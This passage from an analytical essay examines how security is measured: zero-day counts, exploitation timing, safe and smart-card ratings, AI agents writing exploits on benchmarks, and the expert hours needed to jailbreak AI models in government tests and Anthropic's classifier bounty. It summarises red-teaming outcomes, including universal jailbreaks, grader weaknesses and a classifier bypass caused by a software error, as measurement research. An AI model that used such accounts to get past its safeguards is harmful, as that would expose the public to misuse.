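In all of these sources, a growing share of first attacks since about 2020 has come before the patch or within days of publication. The sources do not support the idea that the usual attacker has gone from needing two months to needing none.

### Flaws that nobody exploits

These measures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a minority of all flaws. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant found that even among 2023 flaws that the media covered, 58% were not known to be exploited. For flaws with public exploit code, the figure was 72%.

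Leaving out flaws that are never exploited can make an improvement in security look like a decline. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year, and attackers exploit 20 of them ten days after the patch and another 20 after 110 days. The average time-to-exploit is 60 days. The next year, researchers disclose another 1,000 flaws and attackers again exploit 20 after ten days, but by day 110 so many customers have updated that late attacks are no longer profitable, and nobody attempts them. The average falls to 10 days. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that attackers had become six times as fast, even though the chance that a given flaw is ever exploited has halved, from 4% to 2%.

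Survival analysis avoids this error. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. Applied to software, it would follow every disclosed flaw and report the share still unexploited after each interval. In the example, the share after a month is 98% in both years, and the share after a year rises from 96% to 98%. Survival analysis would also correctly account for the flaws of 2023 that Mandiant had watched for only ten months.

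The closest published work appears to be Lidestri and Rowe's *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School. They modelled the time from disclosure to exploitation, among other intervals, and found that a Weibull distribution fitted their data well. In a Weibull model, the share of flaws still unexploited after *t* days is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the time scale. If *k* is below 1, the risk of exploitation is highest at the start and then declines, which is how the Five Eyes agencies describe attackers' use of flaws. They took some of their data from the Exploit Database, a public archive of exploit code. Code can appear there long before or after the first attack, so a model built on those dates does not directly measure what attackers do.

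### Google's count of zero-days

Google publishes an annual count of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. As SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* notes, some companies call any new vulnerability a zero-day, exploited or not, so counts from different sources may not match.

| Year | First published | Latest figure | In enterprise products | In mobile operating systems |
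|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 63 | – | – |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 | 37% | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 36 (46%) | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | 90 | 43 (48%) | 15 |

*A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives the 2021 total and the first 2023 total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives the 2022 total and the 2023 enterprise share, which Google calculated when its 2023 total was 98.

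Google revises the counts as investigators find old attacks, so the 2025 figure will probably rise by a few. The 2021 figure seems to have changed more. Stone and Sadowski called its 106 zero-days a record, while Charrier and colleagues give the record as 100, in 2023. Google must have recounted 2021 or changed what it includes. Before the two teams joined forces, Mandiant kept its own count, with 81 for 2021 and 55 for 2022. Two groups with good access to the evidence thus differed by 25 zero-days for 2021, more than the change from 2023 to 2024 that commentators treated as news.

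The count also measures vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so hardening can raise it. Three chains of three bugs add nine zero-days to the total. If a new defence forces the same attackers to use five bugs in each chain, they add 15. Google's mobile counts for 2024 and 2025 were the same, nine and 15, and Charrier and colleagues cite longer chains as one cause of the rise. They also say that researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025, whereas earlier they had often found only one or two links. The rise could therefore reflect stronger phones, better investigation or more attacks, but a reader who saw only the total would probably think phones had become weaker.

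### The shift to enterprise products

In 2025, for the first time, almost half of the zero-days Google counted were in products that organisations buy, such as firewalls, servers and software for running virtual machines. That share has risen every year since 2023, mostly because fewer zero-days were found in consumer products. Going by Google's percentages, there were about 36 enterprise and 62 consumer zero-days in 2023, compared with 43 and 47 in 2025.

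Browsers account for much of that decline. Browser zero-days fell by about a third in 2024, according to RedGem's *Google Reports 75 Zero-Days Exploited in 2024*, and in 2025 they made up less than 10% of the total, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues write that this "suggests that browser hardening measures are working". They also say that attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count too. Google has a stake in the hardening explanation because it makes Chrome. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that 11 of the 90 zero-days were in Google's products.

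Attackers' techniques provide some evidence that does not depend on the totals. All the browser sandbox escapes that researchers caught in 2025 went through the operating system or the graphics software for particular chips, rather than through a general flaw in the sandbox. An escape through the driver for one maker's graphics chip works only on phones with that chip, so an attacker who wants to reach every Android user needs several. If attackers were hiding their exploits better, researchers would catch fewer of them, but that does not obviously explain why the ones they catch take this longer route. Together with the poor results of browser entries at Pwn2Own, this makes it likely that browsers have become harder to exploit.

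The case is weaker for phones. Mobile zero-days went from 17 to 9 to 15 in three years, which shows no trend. Google also describes an attack on Samsung phones that avoided the phone's best defences. The attackers sent a malicious image over WhatsApp, and once the victim had downloaded it, a Samsung service scanned it with a flawed image-reading library. That service ran without a sandbox and had access to all the photos and videos on the phone, so the attackers needed only one bug. Google has not confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but two confirmed zero-days of 2025 could be exploited in the same way. Dowd expected buyers to settle for less than the whole device if they could still get the data, and this looks like an example.

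Better detection cannot easily explain the growth in enterprise zero-days, because these products are hard to monitor. Fourteen of the zero-days counted in 2025 were in edge devices, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, and Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher. Missed zero-days in unmonitored firewalls make the shift to enterprise products look smaller than it is, while attackers hiding better in browsers make it look larger.

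Changes in who attacks matter at least as much. Government spies used just over half of the zero-days attributed to them against edge devices and security products, while spyware vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Google attributed ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and none to North Korea, which had used five the year before. The number attributed to financially motivated groups rose from five to nine. These counts are so small that a busy year for a few Chinese teams is enough to move the enterprise share by several percentage points. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also shows a shift toward espionage among the attackers its investigators encountered, with espionage groups rising from 8% to 16% of the total and financially motivated groups falling from 55% to 41%.

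Displacement seems the best description, though the sources do not prove it. The enterprise flaws were often elementary, such as failing to validate input or check a user's permissions, and would have been just as easy to exploit in 2019. Browsers have probably become a worse way in since then, and more of the groups with zero-days probably want a company's files rather than one person's messages. Brokers offer low prices for firewall exploits, which fits this account. Browser users are better off, but it is unclear whether the public as a whole is.

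### Hardening, patching speed and methods

Among these measures, only counts for a single type of product over several years bear directly on hardening, and the browser count is the best of them. Time-to-exploit can contribute only when it compares one published flaw with another. In 2023, attackers quickly exploited a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once exploit code appeared. A flaw in Fortinet's VPN software also drew immediate attention and public exploit code, but attackers took much longer to use it. Mandiant's analysts noted that the Fortinet exploit had to overcome several memory protections and an unusual encoding scheme, whereas the plugin failed to check who was making a request. The two flaws also differed in value to attackers, so the example shows how such a comparison would work more than it measures the effect of a mitigation.

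The figures for n-days alone are the useful ones for judging patching speed. Of the n-days of 2023 that attackers used, they used 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. xm4ch1ne's chart, based on data from the security company Edgescan, puts the average time that organisations took to fix serious flaws in their web applications at about 55 days in 2025, with little change since 2019. An organisation that takes 55 days is too late for more than half of the n-days that attackers use.

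The overall average is a worse guide to how quickly to patch, because time-to-exploit records only the first attacker. A manager who hears that the average attack comes a week before the patch might wrongly conclude that hurrying is pointless. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day in 2025, and at least three more exploited it after Microsoft had released its patches, according to Help Net Security. North Korean hackers were using a flaw in Adobe Flash by September 2017. When it became public the following year, a Russian group began using it within eight days, and updating promptly would have stopped that group's attacks.

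Vendors also sometimes fix security flaws without telling customers. Late in 2025, Google obtained an exploit chain for SonicWall's remote-access devices that used three flaws, only one of them a zero-day. SonicWall had fixed one of the others in March 2024 without giving it a catalogue number, so customers had no warning that the update was a security fix, and lists of exploited vulnerabilities could not easily include the flaw.

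The overall average time-to-exploit mostly reflects attackers' methods, especially how often they use zero-days. It cannot show whether attackers use more zero-days because zero-days have become cheaper or because older methods stopped working. It also covers only attacks that use exploits, which were the way in for 32% of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. In 11%, attackers telephoned someone and talked their way in, so there was no patch date to measure from.

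### AI and the speed of exploitation in 2026

Mandiant attributes most breaches in 2025 to human mistakes and badly run systems, and does not consider it a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". By that account, the fall in average time-to-exploit to −7 days was mainly due to something other than AI. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up the search for flaws and the writing of exploits in 2026, for both attackers and defenders.

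In 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. The case is good evidence that AI can help build a working zero-day exploit outside a laboratory, but it does not show how much time the AI saved, which would require knowing how long the attacker would have needed without it.

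No average for 2026 exists yet. The xm4ch1ne chart shows −10 days for the year, but this is a projection from the earlier figures and is labeled as one. AI could move the average in either direction. Faster discovery gives attackers more zero-days, which would lower it, but vendors with the same tools will find and patch some of those flaws first, which would raise it. AI could also make it worthwhile to write exploits for old flaws that nobody has exploited. If ten flaws first exploited a year after their patches joined a sample of 138 with an average of −7 days, the average would rise to 18 days. This would look like a gain of more than three weeks for defenders, even though attackers would have ten new ways in.

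## Timed attacks under controlled conditions

Researchers cannot easily tell from field data whether a defence is stronger or its attackers are slower, because outsiders don't choose who attacks or record when the attack starts. The safe industry avoids this problem by employing people to attack safes and timing them.

### Safes rated in minutes

UL, the American testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that the TL in ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30 stands for "tool", and that the number is the net working time, in minutes, for which the safe must resist an attack with tools. Net working time includes only the time when a tool is touching the safe. If the testers drill for 20 seconds, spend a minute changing the bit and drill for 20 seconds more, only 40 seconds count. A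 real burglar should therefore need much longer than half an hour to break into a TL-30 safe.

The test also fixes the attackers and their tools. All TL tests use a crew of two, according to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, a manufacturer's guide. The tool limits are specific. For example, the guide lists limits for RSC Level II, a lower class, of 8 pounds for hammers, 5 feet for pry bars and half an inch for drills. The TL-30 test is nearly identical to the TL-15 test apart from the time, with the same tools and usually the same group of UL engineers, according to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says the crew succeeds if it opens the door or makes a six-square-inch hole through the door or front.

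Timed attacks measure the work factor, a concept Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed from safe designers. If the price of gold doubles, more burglars may be interested in a safe, but its rating stays the same.

Manufacturers can still design safes to suit the test. UL (2009) lists attacks on the door and front face for the plain TL-15 and TL-30 classes, and on the body as well for classes marked "X6". Other classes add cutting torches or explosives. American Security says testers get only 5 minutes on the body of a TL-15 safe. A company could put most of a safe's steel in the door, and a burglar who can reach the back would then get in more easily than the label suggests.

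A pass is a censored result, so it gives only a lower bound on the time needed to break in. A TL-30 rating means that two testers did not get in within 30 minutes of work, but they might have succeeded after 31 minutes or 300. Schechter wanted unclaimed rewards to provide a similar lower bound, and UL's test avoids the main weakness of such rewards because UL knows that capable people tried.

### Points for attacks on smart cards

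Attackers may break a smart card, the chip in a bank card or passport, using microscopes, lasers or mathematical analysis of its power consumption. Testing one therefore takes more than a crew with hammers and drills. Evaluators working under Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, convert each attack they find into points for "attack potential". The more points the easiest successful attack needs, the stronger the card.

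The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the rulebook for this scoring, has evaluators rate an attack on elapsed time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the card's design and access to the card. They score each factor once for identification (finding the attack and showing that it works) and again for exploitation (repeating it on another card), then add the two totals. The version from ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, also covers the use of sample chips whose secrets the evaluator already knows.

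Suppose an expert finds that a laser pulse at the right moment makes a payment card skip its PIN check. Finding this takes her three weeks, a restricted manual, 20 cards and a laser bench. A trained technician can then follow her instructions on a stolen card in an afternoon, using the same kind of bench. The points below, on a scale from 0 to 5, only illustrate the arithmetic, because the official table has its own values for each level.

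| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | One afternoon | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 4 | Trained technician | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Restricted manual | 2 | Her instructions | 0 |
| Access to the card | 20 cards | 2 | One card | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser bench | 4 | Laser bench | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 7 |

The attack scores 16 points for identification and 7 for exploitation, a total of 23. An attack with those two scores reversed would also total 23, but it would threaten cardholders much less because each theft would be difficult. The laser attack is hard to develop but fairly easy to repeat, like the iPhone exploit kits that passed from a surveillance customer to criminals. A single total therefore measures the difficulty of the complete attack better than it measures harm.

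Adding points also assumes a rate of exchange between time, skill and equipment. Evaluators agreed on that rate, and it may not match what attackers actually pay. But evaluators who apply the same table can compare their results, which was one aim of the smart card industry's own table. In a presentation, the French testing laboratory CESTI LETI also justified a separate table on the grounds that the state of the art was "evolving extremely quickly" and that powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

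AI is now adding to that problem. Slides on rating software attacks from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, list "Agentic AI" as a new topic under time. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results. It can replace skill as well as save time. If an agent guided a novice through an attack in less time than the month an expert had needed, the score would fall on both expertise and time, even though the product was the same.

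### Timing student intruders

In 1993 researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London tried to measure the security of a whole computer system the way UL measures a safe. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, started from reliability engineering, which measures the probability that a machine runs for a given time without failing. They replaced time with attacker effort, because resistance can't be measured while nobody is attacking. They proposed measuring the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort without a breach, and the mean effort to the next breach.

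The researchers defined effort as a combination of the attacker's education, skill and experience with the time, money and other resources spent. They did not know how to reduce these to one number. In the pilot experiment they avoided part of the problem by choosing 10 to 15 attackers of similar ability, all final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers. The students attacked a network of 22 Sun workstations that other people were using. They had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the file server, so the experiment tested resistance to insiders. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities, and the regular administrator kept running the system with his usual light monitoring. Students reported their own activity, and an experimenter enforced the rules.

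*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. According to a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), which describes undergraduates attacking a distributed system, attackers rarely succeed in the learning phase, and then largely by luck. They succeed much more often in the standard attack phase, but success becomes rare again in the innovative phase, when they have to invent methods.

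Within the standard phase the breaches were statistically equivalent, and the times between them followed an exponential distribution. If the mean time between breaches is *m*, the probability of going *t* hours without one is

exp(−*t*/*m*)

If the mean time between successful attacks, *m*, is 4 hours, the system's chance of surviving the next hour is exp(−1/4), or about 78%, however long the attackers have been working since their last success. The single number *m* therefore describes how well the system resists these attackers during this phase.

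Individual times vary widely under this distribution. With the same 4-hour mean, one breach in 20 takes less than about 12 minutes and one in 20 takes more than about 12 hours. Timing one break-in before a security change and one after it could therefore suggest an improvement or a decline many times larger than the real one. The same caution applies to a single time for jailbreaking an AI model.

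The phases also limit how far a defender can extrapolate. If a company fixes all the flaws that students find with standard methods, later attackers reach the innovative phase sooner, and the old value of *m* no longer applies. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about searches for unknown errors concerns the innovative phase, and the experiments offered no comparable formula for it.

A later study was larger but less controlled. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) studied an international cyber defence exercise with over 100 participants. They used network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers to work out the time to compromise for 34 successful attacks. They then compared those times with 18 ways of estimating a system's security from CVSS scores, the standard severity ratings for vulnerabilities.

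CVSS data alone did not accurately predict how long a system would withstand attack. Estimates that used more of the data did better, and those that counted all of a system's vulnerabilities were more promising than those based only on the most severe one. Attackers seem to benefit from having several ways in, perhaps because they can't know beforehand which will work.

Holm's team timed only the attacks that succeeded. Suppose half the attacks on a well-defended server would take one day and half would take ten, and the exercise lasts two days. The successful attacks would typically take one day, the same as on a weak server that every attack compromises in a day. The two servers would look different only if the data included the failed attacks as censored results.

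An earlier paper from Idaho National Laboratory, *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), estimated the effect of security improvements that removed 86% of the vulnerabilities in an industrial control system. The estimated time needed to compromise the component on the main attack path rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. These times come from a model rather than from timed attacks. They suggest that a defender can fix most known flaws and still leave the easiest route almost as easy as before.

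### AI agents as the attacker

Timing human attackers is a poor way to compare defences because people learn. A student who has broken into one workstation will probably be faster at the next, whether or not it is better protected. An AI agent can start every attempt with no memory of the previous one, and researchers can run it hundreds of times with the same instructions. Unlike a collection of old exploits, it can also look for a way around each defence.

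*ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests how well agents can exploit flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each of 41 flaws, the agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must write an exploit. The benchmark scores 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flaw to running any code in the V8 process. A program checks each result, without a human or AI judge. All mitigations in the normal release stay on.

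The agent gets 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. *ExploitBench* counts turns because the prices of the models it tested differ by a factor of about ten, so a dollar limit would penalise models whose makers charge more. Turns are also an imperfect unit, since one model may do much more in a turn than another, but they don't change when a company cuts its prices.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test. The total rose to 21 when they added a variant in which the test program prompts a model to use all its turns or finish in time. Part of that gain may come from extra tries, because each variant had three trials. No other model achieved full code execution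 on any flaw in either variant, though one did so on two flaws when run with its developer's own software.

The tiers show which defence stopped each model. All the models could trigger the flaws, but none before Claude Opus 4.6 made progress inside the V8 sandbox. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's later model, was the only one to escape the sandbox reliably, doing so for more than half of the flaws. The sandbox had been almost a complete barrier to the previous generation of models.

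The table compares the two Anthropic models. The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Cheng and colleagues. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that automatically tests open-source software.

| Test | Conditions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | Several hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 | 2 | 181 |
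| Full hijacks of OSS-Fuzz software | About 7,000 starting points, fully patched targets | 0 | 10 |
| *ExploitBench*, full code execution | 41 flaws, mitigations on, 300 turns, both variants | 0 | 21 |
| *ExploitGym*, using the intended flaw | 898 flaws, mitigations off, two hours | 15 | 157 |

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable, ran the Claude trials on both academic benchmarks. The *ExploitBench* team checked the results and transcripts. Outsiders can't yet check much of Anthropic's own search for new flaws because, as of April 2026, vendors had fixed fewer than 1% of those it found.

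In the bottom two rows, Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the flaws in the main *ExploitBench* test, with mitigations on, and on 17% of those in *ExploitGym*, with mitigations off. This doesn't show that mitigations help attackers, because the two benchmarks use different flaws, time limits and information. Measuring what the mitigations add would require running *ExploitGym* with them switched on.

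Exploits also differ in reliability, which a count of successes does not reflect. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits depended partly on chance. Lee said he and an earlier exploit's author had considered the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

### What a working exploit costs

Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, searching for new flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets anyone crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this number only makes sense with hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

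The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding, or *a*/*q* in the notation of the economics section. At about $20 a run and one success in a thousand, that is $20,000, or 400 times the $50 figure. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success. If every run had the same chance of finding the flaw, the 95% confidence interval for the average cost of a success would be about $3,600 to $790,000. If any of the several dozen findings would do, the cost falls to roughly $500 each.

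These are mostly the costs of finding flaws, and exploiting a flaw can cost much more. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a way for a virtual machine to corrupt its host's memory but could not turn it into a working exploit.

Dollar figures for AI attacks also depend on list prices. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, records the tokens (the small units of text that AI companies bill for) and dollars used in all 500 of its runs, with two attempts per agent at each of 50 tasks. It prices OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A run that used 4 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $20 + $6, or $26. If one run in five succeeded, each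 success would cost $130. If OpenAI halved its prices, that figure would drop to $65, even with the same software and the same agent. The total leaves out the cost of the computers the agent works on and the people who set up the runs.

For attacks on digital money, researchers can measure the gain directly. SCONE-bench asks an agent to steal from copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In the updated version, which uses 12 contracts that attackers exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the revenue of their best models has recently doubled every 0.7 months. Revenue corresponds to *G* in the stopping rule, the attacker's gain, not to *C*, the attacker's cost. It also depends heavily on a few large contracts, one of which only Mythos Preview could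 exploit. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, so a later model can improve on its score only by taking more from the same contracts.

### Holding the attacker or the defence fixed

The same software can look less secure when it is tested with a newer model. In the Firefox test, both models were given the same flaws, but the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181. The increase was much smaller in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026), which ran its method on one set of JavaScript flaws with several models. The April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus model produced 222 exploits and the September version 237, an increase of 7%. The paper attributes the gain to newer training data, but that data could also have included public write-ups of the same flaws. This is a problem for tests built on known vulnerabilities,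 and SCONE-bench avoids it by using only exploits reported after the models' training data ended.

To compare defences, researchers should keep the attacker's model version, surrounding software, instructions, turn limit and number of tries the same, and put the same flaws behind each defence. To compare attackers, they should keep the target software, the flaws and the definition of success the same and change only the model or team. Calif's challenge used this second design, giving every team the same two macOS bugs.

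Suppose a browser maker tests an old and a new version of its browser with an old and a new model, and counts the successes in 100 attempts.

| | Old browser | New browser |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 5 |
| New model | 80 | 40 |

The rows show that the new browser is harder to break. It cut the old model's successes by 75% and the new model's by 50%. The columns show that the attacker improved at the same time. If the company tested each browser only with the best model of its day, successes would rise from 20 to 40, and the browser would appear to have become twice as easy to break. Users are still worse off than before, because they face the new model and the hardening did not fully offset its improvement.

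The size of the improvement also depends on the attacker. A defence that completely stops a weak model may barely slow a strong one, as the V8 sandbox results suggest. Researchers therefore need to test with both an old reference model, to keep results comparable over time, and the strongest current model, to measure how much protection remains.

UL's ratings work because a buyer can look up the attacker that the standard specifies. The current edition of UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011, reaffirmed in 2020) defines the crew, tools and rules behind each rating. An AI-based rating would likewise need to name the model version and all the settings. That model would be harder to keep available than a set of hand tools, because companies withdraw old models. A model whose weights anyone can download is a safer reference, since a laboratory can store a copy and run it again years later.

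## Expert hours needed to jailbreak an AI model

In tests of AI safeguards, testers record how many hours people spend trying to jailbreak a model. This measure resembles a safe's burglary rating, which is based on how long the safe resists a break-in, but no standard specifies who the attackers are, what tools they use or what counts as a successful jailbreak.

### How a timed test runs

At the AI Security Institute, staff specialists pose as malicious users and try to jailbreak models. Companies give them API access, sometimes before the public release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The specialists work on one category of forbidden request at a time, and the Institute records how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak.

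The Institute has defined a successful jailbreak in more than one way. In its best-known comparison, the model had to comply with a high share of the forbidden requests. In its comparisons between companies and between types of request, the answers also had to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because getting past a safeguard often makes the answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It scored 74% normally, 32% under one kind of attack and 49% under another.

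AI companies also run bounties, in which outsiders attack the model for money and the company afterwards estimates how many hours they spent. The Institute's tests have always ended in a jailbreak, so they show how long one took. If a bounty ends without one, the hours spent are only a lower bound on the hours needed, as with a safe that withstands a 30-minute test.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

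The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cites a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The figure compares the Institute's jailbreak times of 7 hours for one leading system and 10 minutes for an earlier one, a ratio of 42. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which that passage of the press release does not mention. Computer Weekly then reported that the time had risen "across multiple model generations".

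The two times measure different kinds of work, because the older system had a published weakness, while the specialists had to invent a method for the newer one. If nobody had published that weakness, the older system might also have taken hours. If the newer system's jailbreak leaked, someone copying it might need only minutes. In the terms used for smart cards, the ratio compares exploitation of the older system with identification of an attack on the newer one. The newer system was still an improvement, because many people who want to misuse a model can copy a published method but could not invent a new one.

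There are also only two times. Suppose that the time to a jailbreak varies from one attempt to the next in the way that the times of the Swedish student intruders did, following an exponential distribution. If the two systems were equally strong, the chance that the newer one would take at least *r* times as long as the older one is

1/(1 + *r*)

For *r* = 42 this is 1/43, or about 2%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of the average times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600, with "roughly 40-fold" in the middle on a logarithmic scale. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because applying a known method is not a random search.

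One bias in this comparison understates the defenders' progress. Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the Institute develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the attackers were probably more skilled by the time they attacked the newer system. With only their earlier skills, they might have needed much more than seven hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

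### Differences within a single year's models

In an example Davies gave, his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold gap. The choice of request mattered almost as much as the six months between the two systems. The Institute found that safeguards covered requests unevenly even within a single category, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Some safeguards, such as separate monitoring programs, cover only one kind of misuse. Biology may also be easier to defend because fewer harmless questions resemble the forbidden ones, so a strict filter annoys fewer customers.

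The gap between companies, 30 minutes against five hours in Davies's talk, comes mostly from how much work each has put into its defences. Making a model more intelligent does not by itself make it secure. In a public competition to attack models, run by the Institute and the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that the weaker program monitoring it does not.

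Expert hours are also a poor measure of security for open-weight models, whose weights (internal parameters) anyone can download. The Institute's attack times for these models were very short, similar to those for poorly defended hosted models. A user with the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitor. The developer cannot repair downloaded copies, because they run on other people's machines.

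In 2026, the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and how much the updates changed them is unknown.

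The six hours needed for cyber requests, compared with the ten minutes that Davies reported for requests outside biology, looks like progress. Developers may well have extended their stronger defences from biology to cyber. However, the two figures come from different models, and Davies did not say which requests the ten minutes covered.

Results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, were less encouraging. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, writes that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI said it had reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip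 searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. A search on that scale should remove the easier jailbreaks before human experts start, so the experts might have been faster without it, but even with the search their quickest attacks took only hours.

### Three thousand hours without a jailbreak

Anthropic's bounties produced much larger numbers. The company was testing classifiers that screen both requests and answers for a list of forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including professors, experienced testers and newcomers. The paper counts 183 of the 405 as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

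The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic picked questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Participants learned which answers had passed and usually had a second try. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all.

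None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's. The most successful participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

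Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious version of an estimate by Sharma and colleagues, who arrived at 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided each participant's usage log into blocks of time, counted the blocks with any activity, and adjusted the total using self-reported hours from a survey. They warn that the self-reports may make the estimate too high.

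Zero breaks can still set a limit on the rate of breaks. If breaks happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*). That chance falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below

3/*T*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *T* = 3,000 hours, the rate is below about one break per 1,000 hours, and with the estimate of 4,720 hours, it is below about one per 1,600. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, ten people who each worked 100 hours would have a 63% chance of breaking the system.

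This calculation assumes a constant success rate per hour, so one person's thousandth hour, another person's first and an expert's tenth all count the same. Three thousand hours shared among 183 people is about 16 hours each. The student intruders rarely succeeded while they were still learning the system, and the average participant may not have got much further than that. In a later Anthropic test, people who found a universal jailbreak reported spending 27 hours on it on average. If a good attacker needs that long, a thousand people could spend 16 hours each without finding one, and applying the rule of three to their 16,000 hours would wrongly suggest a rate below one per 5,000 hours.

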